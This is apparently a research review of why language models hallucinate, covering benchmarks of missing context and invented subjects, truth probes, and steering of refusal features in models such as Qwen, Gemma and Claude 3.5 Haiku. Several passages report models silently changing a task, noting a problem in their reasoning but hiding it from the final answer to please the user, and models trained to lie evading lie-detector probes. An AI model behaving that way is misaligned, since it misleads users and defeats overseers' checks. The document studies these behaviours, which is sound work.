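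Hao and colleagues tested seven models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored each response against a list of requirements it had extracted from the request, and a response was perfect only if it met all of them. Depending on the model and task, only 4% to 29% of responses were perfect, but an imperfect response didn't necessarily contain invented text.

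When a piece of text was missing, some models changed the task without flagging the change, and judged how well the response summarised the article instead of how well it answered the query. Others invented an article and analysed it, in some cases after labelling it hypothetical.

A model that labels its article as hypothetical isn't hallucinating, because it doesn't present the article as real. The label is also evidence that the absence affected the model's hidden states. Unlabelled inventions could come from models that lacked information about the absence or from models that had it and continued anyway. When a model changes the task, the result is even harder to interpret. The model may have registered the gap and worked around it, or it may have continued with a more familiar task that suited the texts it had.

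Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating these possibilities in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They showed models 142 photographs of rooms and gave instructions about an object that wasn't there, such as a frying pan on an empty stove. OpenAI's o3 pointed out that the object was missing 28% of the time, and GPT-4o 44%. When the researchers instead asked directly whether the object was present, accuracy rose to 96% for o3 and 90% for GPT-4o.

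Every object in this part of the test was absent, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. A bias toward "no" may explain why a small Qwen model scored 96%, since it scored only 3% on questions about contradictions, where the correct answer was "yes". That bias can't explain o3's result, because o3 scored 98% on another set of questions where the answer was "yes".

Yan and colleagues conclude that strong models often recognise a problem but suppress it in order to comply with the user. Their evidence comes from a version of the test in which models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Across four kinds of hidden problem, GPT-4o identified the problem in its reasoning 41% of the time, but in its final answer only 18% of the time. For absent objects, however, GPT-4o's gap was only about five percentage points, and o3 had none. When these models failed to mention in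 their answers that an object was absent, they usually hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning either.

Besides lacking the signal or failing to use it, a model may work out that the frying pan is absent only when the question calls for it. A direct question changes the input and therefore the hidden states, so a correct answer shows that the model can compute the information, but not that its hidden states already contained it while it was describing the pan. Requiring the model to ask a clarifying question had a similar effect. With that requirement, 95% of o3's responses across the four kinds of problem raised the relevant issue, but when asking was optional, it asked a question only 14% of the time.

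### Subjects that don't exist

Other experiments ask complete questions about things that don't exist. They test whether a model detects that a subject is unfamiliar, so they bear more on the validity claim than on the context claim. The two claims are related, though, because a question about an invented festival implies that the festival exists, much as a question about "this X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray.

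Jung and Gonen (2026) built a set of 62,411 invented subjects for *PhantomBench*. To make technical terms, they joined parts of real words and substituted the results into real terms. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make names of events, works and places, they combined common patterns with rarer phrases, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search for part of the set suggested that 4.6% of the subjects did exist, but removing these didn't change the findings.

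For each subject, Jung and Gonen asked whether it existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted a response as a hallucination if another model judged that it did not abstain. Six small and medium-sized models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the subject existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was often much wider in the other models they tested, as these results for invented terms show.

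| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Larger and newer models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.3 70B invented meanings about twice as often as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so slightly more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS 20B invented fewer meanings with more reasoning, but at the medium setting it still gave meanings for 41% of the terms.

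Questions about meaning may exaggerate the problem, because someone could reasonably explain what a phrase such as "hemophilia lymphoma" would mean from its parts. The parts don't indicate when a phrase originated, so the gap between GPT-OSS 20B's results and its 4% on existence is stronger evidence for the questions about dates and places.

The gap resembles the one Yan and colleagues found for missing objects and has the same possible explanations. The models may have had a signal of unfamiliarity that didn't affect their answers about dates and places, or they may have produced that signal only when the question was about existence. A general tendency to answer "no" to questions about existence could also contribute. The models that abstained most often on invented subjects also tended to abstain more often on common real ones, so some of their abstentions weren't specific to unfamiliar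 subjects.

Jung and Gonen also tested eight models on real subjects, both common ones and rare ones that appeared no more than 15 times in the document collection. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of subject, abstention rates on invented subjects correlated at 0.78 with those on rare subjects and 0.31 with those on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare subjects. When they abstained on common subjects, they more often accepted that the subject existed and declined only to give the detail requested.

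We would expect this similarity if models respond to whether a term is familiar rather than whether it exists. A model cannot directly distinguish a term that nobody uses from one that its training text happened not to include. It can avoid a false answer without making that distinction, since "I don't recognise this term" is appropriate in both cases.

An abstention can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions and found that 17% also contained a false claim about something related. One model correctly wrote that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", then described a different incident that hadn't happened either.

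### Facts that a model can state but doesn't use

Missing images and invented subjects test whether a model detects that it lacks information, but a model can also make errors when it has the facts it needs. For its paired-scientist test, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* used 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two similar scientists and a final detail that ruled one out. Across eight configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had stated both deciding facts correctly when asked about them separately.

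Adding both scientists' profiles to the prompt almost eliminated the errors. Six of the eight configurations then made none, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the two people when given the facts, but had trouble recalling the right facts while making the comparison.

The proposed explanation is that a strong association from training outweighs a detail in the question. For example, a model asked which physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, may choose Einstein because the phrase "special relativity" is so closely associated with him.

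In every configuration, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. The association would therefore have to be between a person and a particular fact. The researchers couldn't test this directly because they didn't have access to the models' training data, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

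A second test shows that a model can also fail to use information in the prompt. The test contains 500 everyday choices in which an obvious response conflicts with a stated requirement. In a similar example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking seems sensible because the distance is short, but the car has to be there. Error rates on the test ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Every question contained the necessary information, so missing context and rare facts didn't cause these errors.

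The two tests support the general idea behind the unused-signal explanation. But the unused information in them is about scientists or cars, not about whether the model's answer is true. A model could fail to use a fact and also have no signal that its answer was wrong.

### What happens when a model may say "I don't know"

The test of paired scientists also required a choice, so a model that was unsure had to guess. The errors therefore include both guesses and confident mistakes. Kim and colleagues argue that combining the two is a widespread problem in research on hallucination. They surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, and 23 agreed that it should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

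Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, each in many wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations (confidently wrong in every wording), 62% were semantic illusions (right in at least one), and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% of the errors and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%.

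This suggests that the models had some information about what they didn't know, and that ordinary instructions didn't bring it out. But the classification method may overstate the change. If a model never gave the right answer, a single "I don't know" to any version of the question was enough to move the error out of the confabulation category. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models would usually abstain on these questions.

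It also doesn't show how selectively the models said "I don't know". If a model gave the right answer to any version, the error counted as a semantic illusion, however often the model said "I don't know" to the other versions. A model that said "I don't know" at random would also turn many confabulations into expressions of uncertainty. To show that the models had a useful signal, the researchers would have to compare how often the models abstained on questions they could answer and on questions they couldn't.

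Kim and colleagues also tested methods for detecting hallucinations. Seven methods based on uncertainty estimates gave their highest average scores to responses in the uncertain category, which aren't hallucinations under a strict definition. A method can therefore appear to detect hallucinations well when it mainly detects doubt the model has already expressed. With the invitation to say "I don't know", these methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. Methods that used the model's internal states were the best at detecting confabulations, and those that relied on its stated uncertainty were the worst.

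## Whether hidden states register that an answer is unknown

To test whether models register that an answer is unknown, researchers have asked them to rate their own answers and have trained probes on their hidden states.

### Asking models to rate their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the answer, asked whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True). These estimates were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and they improved when the model saw several of its own answers before judging one of them. This may be because answers that disagree are a reason for doubt, as with the three different dates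 DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday.

P(True) requires an answer to judge, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, how often their answers would be right. They called this P(IK), for "I know". Models trained on trivia questions could partly predict which maths, coding and story-completion problems they would get right, but their estimates were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, which counts against both the context claim and the validity claim.

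But a model could predict its own success well by learning which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had trained on different text. Each predicted its own success only slightly better than the other's, so most of what P(IK) measured may have been the difficulty of the question.

### Probes for truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. They used 6,084 simple statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", on six topics. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran each statement through the models OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, saved the hidden states at five layers, and trained a small neural network on those states to classify the statements as true or false. They trained it on five topics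 and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on a larger Llama model and again got good results, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. They then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would have scored about 18%, because it would have been wrong wherever it was right before. The probes were therefore somewhat sensitive to negation, but they couldn't have been detecting truth. Adding the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

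Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training statements. They didn't conclude that models have no beliefs. A system may need to track the truth to do other things well, and they consider it an empirical question whether language models do.

Later work has improved the probes without fully answering this objection. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, got better results by reading the hidden states at the tokens that contain the answer, such as the name of a city in a longer sentence. Their probes generalised only between tasks that required similar skills, which is evidence against a single signal for truth. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that linear classifiers were part of the difficulty. Small non-linear probes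 scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did best in five of six tests on unfamiliar datasets.

A probe can also pass every ordinary test while detecting something other than what researchers intended. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses models that follow instructions about which answer to give. If the prescribed answer always has the same relation to the truth in the training examples, a probe may learn to detect either the prescribed answer or the truth, and testing it on new examples of the same kind can't show which. Researchers need examples in which that relation differs, just as Levinstein and Herrmann used negated statements to separate truth from its correlates.

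*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which were probes. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. The probes did much worse on 13 models that had learned to lie through training. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Hallucination may be even harder to detect this way, because a model that invents a stranger's birthday may lack the contrary belief that a detector could find in a liar.

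### Familiar subjects and false answers

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether hidden states show that an answer is true or only that the subject is familiar. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may falsely say that she was born in Portland. It may also falsely say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name and the city often appear together in the text it learned from.

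Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 prompts of this kind. They sorted the wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model produces its answer, and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

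Methods for detecting errors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on Llama's unassociated hallucinations, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. The hidden states that produced "Chicago" looked much like those that produced a correct answer. After being trained to refuse, Llama refused in 82% of unassociated cases but only 33% of associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. There is strong evidence that models have some signal of whether a subject is familiar, but much weaker evidence that they have a signal of whether a particular statement is true. A familiarity signal would be less useful for detecting errors about famous people than about obscure ones. Associated hallucinations, which draw on recalled information about the subject, made up about 29% of Llama's errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia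 readers, compared with about 1% on the most obscure.

### Doubt in a model of classical Chinese

A model may have an internal signal of familiarity that never shows in its text. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model only on classical Chinese. It had no post-training, so nobody had taught it when to say "I don't know".

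Chen and colleagues measured the model's perplexity, which indicates how improbable a text is according to a model. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = [P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/30, its perplexity on that text is 30. Researchers can measure this by feeding the model a finished text and recording the probability it gives each token, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

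They compared three groups of 92 historical descriptions:

| Description | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | The general Huo Qubing marches from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Fabricated event | An emperor orders the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real event with an invented detail | The poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

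The model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high for fabricated events as for real ones. It hadn't simply memorised the real descriptions, since none appeared in full more than once in its training text. But shorter phrases did recur, such as the words for Huo Qubing marching from Longxi, which appeared 40 times. The words for conquering the Arab Empire never appeared. The model may have learned which names and actions go together without representing whether an event took place.

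Chen and colleagues tested whether the model expressed doubt by generating 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counting phrases such as "not known" and "have not heard". These phrases appeared in 8.3% of continuations for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. In classical texts, officials often begin with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model had learned to use phrases of doubt where these officials would.

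A model's perplexity and its expressions of doubt can diverge because the model predicts a phrase such as "I have not heard of this" as a continuation, just as it predicts the date after "Her birthday is". If people wrote the phrase out of politeness, a model can predict the text well without connecting the phrase to its own unfamiliarity with an event.

The reversal is less certain than the lack of useful doubt, because the evidence for the reversal comes from seven successive stages of one training run. Chen and colleagues again found no sign that models expressed doubt when they should in seven other small models, trained on English or Japanese. Perplexity distinguished real from fabricated events in all but the two smallest Japanese models.

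Chen and colleagues argue that predicting text is not enough to teach a model to say "I don't know" appropriately. The results of Kadavath and colleagues suggest a narrower conclusion, that text prediction can make a model able to report its uncertainty without making it do so routinely. Their models were also mostly base models, though far larger, and gave calibrated estimates when the prompt showed them how.

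Perplexity is also limited as a warning signal. Chen and colleagues wrote the fabricated events themselves, but a model that hallucinates generates its own text, usually from tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so that text may not have high perplexity.

### Correct answers inside models that give wrong ones

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the correct answer inside models that had just failed to give it. They asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 short factual questions each, such as where a person was born. Each model failed on 358 to 426 of them, which means that the first token of the correct answer wasn't the model's top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit.

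For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson examined the hidden states just before the answer began. They counted the correct answer as decodable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight decoys taken from answers to other questions of the same kind. For a birthplace, the decoys were other people's birthplaces. This rules out hidden states that merely indicated that the answer should be a city.

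The study used three decoders. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to an earlier hidden state, skipping the layers in between. A tuned lens first translates the state into the form the last layer would produce. The third was a probe trained to distinguish correct answers from decoys, with an identical probe trained on random labels for comparison.

| Decoder | Failures with a decodable correct answer |
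|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Tuned lens | 33% to 43% |
| Trained probe | 27% to 31% |
| All three decoders agree | 10% to 16% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10% to 15% |

With eight decoys, the correct token would score highest by chance one time in nine, or 11%, close to the result for random labels. The trained probe beat the random-label control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so in a minority of failures the hidden states contained information that favoured the correct answer. The decoders often disagreed about which failures these were, so no single decoder can be taken to show what a model knows.

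Ruscio and Thompson next asked what kept the correct token from winning. A model scores each token v by multiplying its final hidden state h by a vector for that token, and the highest score wins. They changed h only along the direction u of the correct token:

h′ = h + (T − h · u) u

Here T is the typical value of h · u when the model answers correctly. This edit made the correct first token rank first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so less than 1% of the time. But the researchers had to know the correct answer to make the edit, and it worked whether or not the answer had been decodable. Failures with a decodable answer were, if anything, harder to correct. The result therefore shows that more support for the correct token would usually have been enough, but not that the model already had that support available.

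When the model continued from a corrected first token, the full answer was right in only 31% to 38% of the original failures. For example, if the answer is San Francisco, a model given "San" could still continue with "Diego".

Rewording the prompt gave better evidence that a model can have a fact and fail to use it. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one prompt format produced the correct answer and another didn't. Ruscio and Thompson copied a hidden state from the successful run into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the network, and let the remaining layers run. The correct first token then became the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. States copied from a different question worked at most 12% of the time, so the copied state carried information about that particular fact.

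A model may use such information even when it answers incorrectly. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction of the correct token from a middle layer, that token's final score fell relative to the wrong token's, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The evidence for the correct answer reached the output, but stronger support for another answer outweighed it. Ruscio and Thompson describe this result as provisional because some repeated questions may have been matched to the wrong records. They also withdrew a conclusion from an earlier version of the paper, in which a processing error had distorted the final hidden states.

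This is evidence that some of a model's knowledge doesn't determine its output, but not that the model has a signal warning of a wrong answer, because the decoders find the correct answer only when someone already knows which token to look for. A model could hold weak evidence for one city and stronger evidence for another without any internal signal that the stronger candidate is wrong.

### Separating the model's knowledge from the question

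*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) examines the warning signal itself. It introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts, and 488 about events after the models' training data was supposed to end. Kazei used the questions mainly on three small assistants, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and probed their hidden states at the end of each question, before the answer began.

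If a test contains only easy questions about the past and impossible ones about recent events, a probe can predict errors by recognising years such as 2025. The obscure questions prevent this, because a probe can't use the date to tell which answers about events before the cut-off will be wrong. For example, the training text probably included who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, but Qwen confidently named the wrong actor.

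Obscurity may also be visible in the wording, though. A model computes its hidden states from the question, so any property of the question that predicts errors is likely to be readable from the hidden states too. A probe that predicts errors 80% of the time might be doing no more than a classifier that never saw the model. Kazei therefore trained four classifiers without any access to the hidden states. One used the words of the question, and another used simple measurements of the text. The other two added the subject area and then the expected difficulty. The measure of what the hidden states contribute is:

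margin = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the best classifier without hidden states

Qwen answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations. The probabilities of the words in Qwen's answers were a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. They averaged about 0.90 per token for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, and the most confident confabulations averaged about 0.95.

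Among questions the models didn't answer correctly, a probe distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming confabulations with a margin of 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma. The margin for Llama was 2.2 points, which is within the noise, but there was little to distinguish because Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent-event questions it didn't answer correctly.

The margins for predicting correct answers were much smaller. In Qwen, the hidden states added 2.4 points across all questions and 3.0 points on questions about events before the cut-off. On obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best classifier without hidden states. Resampling the data suggested that the margin across all questions was real, but the other two were consistent with zero.

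The refusal signal is weaker evidence of what the model knows than its margin might suggest. The hidden state at the end of the question determines the first word of the answer, so if a model is about to refuse, the state has to reflect that somehow. Qwen's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the words most closely associated with the probe's direction were versions of "as". All 147 refusals were to questions about recent events. Qwen seems to have refused when a question looked recent, and it never refused an obscure question about the past, although it got two thirds of those wrong.

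### Steering refusals and confabulations

Kazei then tested whether the refusal direction affected Qwen's behavior, using 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. Kazei added a vector along the refusal direction once, at the end of each question, and let the model answer normally. The vector sizes below are relative to the typical length of the hidden state.

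| Original response | Result | 1.2 away from refusal | No push | 0.9 towards refusal | 1.8 towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Starts like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong answer | Ends as a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Remains a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Remains correct | 93% | 100% | 57% | 53% |

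Pushing Qwen's hidden states along a direction towards refusal made almost every wrong answer start like a refusal, but only 30% of the responses ended as refusals. In the rest, Qwen wrote an opening such as "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Kazei got about the same rate of refusals by forcing Qwen to begin with those words, without changing its hidden states. The direction therefore seems to control the first word, after which Qwen continues the text.

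Pushing Qwen away from refusal mostly produced confabulations. If Qwen had been refusing questions it knew the answers to, the push should have produced correct answers instead. Nearly all of its correct answers stayed correct under the same push, so the push didn't damage its ability to recall facts. When Kazei instead pushed along the direction that best predicted correctness, pushing either way had about the same effect, with no sign that it added knowledge.

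Adding vectors no longer than the hidden state itself turned 30% to 40% of Gemma's wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for vectors in random directions. A much longer vector raised the share to 87%. The evidence for Llama was only suggestive, partly because Llama had few confabulations to change.

Kazei also looked for a more specific sign of confabulation using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke each hidden state down into 50 features from a dictionary of 32,768. One feature was active in every refusal, and pushing hidden states along it made all 30 wrong answers tested start like refusals. Kazei found no similar feature for confabulation. The features most closely associated with wrong answers concerned the topic, phrasing or format of an attempted answer.

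On this evidence, Qwen attempts an answer by default and confabulates when the fact is missing, without entering a special state. Other researchers have found the opposite default in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tend to abstain unless features for familiar names suppress that tendency. Kazei's search could also have missed such a state, because the autoencoder was trained on the base version of Qwen and captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states. A signal spread across many features also wouldn't appear as a single feature.

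Qwen's results don't generalise to Llama. Kazei repeated the correctness test on PopQA and TriviaQA, two older sets of factual questions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Llama's hidden states added 24.9 and 21.3 points to the best classifier without hidden states, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Most of Llama's margin remained when Kazei left out refusals. A Llama probe trained on one dataset kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when tested on the others, whereas the probes for Qwen and Gemma failed to transfer. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did little better than the smaller one. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama 3's post-training that taught it to refuse questions it would get wrong.

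Kazei didn't systematically check ConfabQA's reference answers, and an automated review of 400 questions about recent events flagged 22 for wrong answers or false premises and another 43 for ambiguity. Regrading the responses with web searches left the main margins positive. The probes read only the state before the answer, while Orgad and colleagues found the clearest signal at the answer itself, so Qwen's hidden states might register an error slightly later.

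### What a successful probe can show

Few studies compare their probes with classifiers that see only the question. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* reports scores of 0.77 to 0.95 for a probe that measures how narrowly a model concentrates on particular tokens. It rules out the length of the prompt and answer, the final punctuation and the number of digits as explanations, but not the words of the question. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base, and the identifier alone was enough to score 0.98. The hidden states added at most 0.004 to what the output already revealed in that task, and 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.

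Probes of hidden states should therefore also be compared with the model's output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the signal that probes had picked up in 14 models. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden states of 12 models to choose between possible answers. On three tests of knowledge, these choices were less accurate than the models' own in all 36 comparisons, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

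The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On these questions, the hidden states beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41 points, although the advantage disappeared in a model with 14 billion parameters. Most of this signal was present even when Armstrong and colleagues calculated the direction from the answers without the questions. It also carried over to ordinary true and false statements, so it probably reflected truth to some extent. In these cases, some models' hidden states favour the truth while their output favours a common error, as the unused-signal explanation predicts. But the result gives no reason to expect the same when a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, because popular misconceptions are a special kind of error.

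A probe that beats both comparisons shows that the network has computed something about its knowledge that isn't obvious from the question's wording or the output. Llama's correctness signal beats the first comparison by a wide margin, which is hard to reconcile with the absolute form of the validity claim. This doesn't show that the signal affects whether Llama answers. Kazei's attempt to steer with a correctness direction had little effect, but that was in Qwen, which had hardly any such signal.

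## Manipulating the decision to answer or abstain

A correctness signal such as Llama's can prevent a hallucination only if it affects what the model writes. Researchers have looked for signals that do by searching for the parts of a network that control whether it answers, then strengthening or weakening them while the model ran.

### Features and attribution graphs

Single numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret, because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers and reuses each number for several of them. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Kazei used, approximates a hidden state x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

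x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each vector d is the direction of one feature, the number a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. They can also use d as a steering vector.

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another and the output for a given prompt. It has a node for each important feature and a link wherever one feature raises or lowers another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced the parts of the network that process each token position with 30 million features, but kept the original attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions.

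The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested each hypothesis by changing the features in Haiku itself. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. But when they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". A guess is a more likely continuation of that text than an admission of ignorance, as it is after "Her birthday is".

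The graph for the apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sports raise the probability of naming a sport. Features that respond to any conversation between a human and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which make an opening such as "I apologize" more likely. The tokens of Batkin's name also activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features, so Haiku apologizes. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku declines by default, because the conversation format activates the "can't answer" features whatever the question is.

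Asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features.

Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that Haiku quite consistently claimed he plays chess. When the researchers suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Underspecified".

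Activating the "unknown name" features, however, didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The researchers also traced a hallucination that occurred without intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

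None of the "known answer" features were active in the Batson case. Several were active in the Karpathy case, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

Anthropic's summary attributes such errors to a model recognising a name but having no other information about the person. Haiku seems to have had more information than that about Karpathy, since it gave a paper from the right field. But it lacked the fact needed to answer the question, and the features that suppressed its refusal didn't reflect this.

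### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

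They then used sparse autoencoders trained on the base models, and gave each feature a score:

separation = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

To find a feature for known subjects in general, they took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They found a feature for unknown subjects in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-subject feature, while the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-subject feature. The best features were in the middle layers.

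Ferrando and colleagues tested the two features on the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions about unknown subjects:

| Change to the model | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| None | Refuses some of the questions |
| Strengthen the unknown-subject feature | Refuses almost all of them |
| Strengthen the known-subject feature | Refuses slightly fewer |
| Stop the network from writing along the unknown-subject direction | Refuses far fewer |

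Strengthening the unknown-subject feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-subject feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so the experiment shows what the features can do when strongly amplified, and their normal influence may be smaller. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

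The autoencoders were trained only on the base model, but the directions they found controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal of familiarity that the base model already had. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to predict text leaves a model with no record of what it knows.

The signal may exist because it helps the model recall facts. Some of Gemma's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, copy facts from a subject's name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the known-subject feature increased it. Such a signal could help a network predict text even if the network never outputs "I don't know".

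Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew a subject. Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown subjects, and steering the two features shifted that answer only slightly, although the same features strongly influenced refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors on questions the model did answer. In an older Gemma assistant, the best feature scored 0.73 at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. This feature also responded to news reports in which a cause or condition was undisclosed. It predicts errors moderately well, but it is separate from the features for familiar names, and this result doesn't show that it influences the answer.

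### What an abstention direction contains

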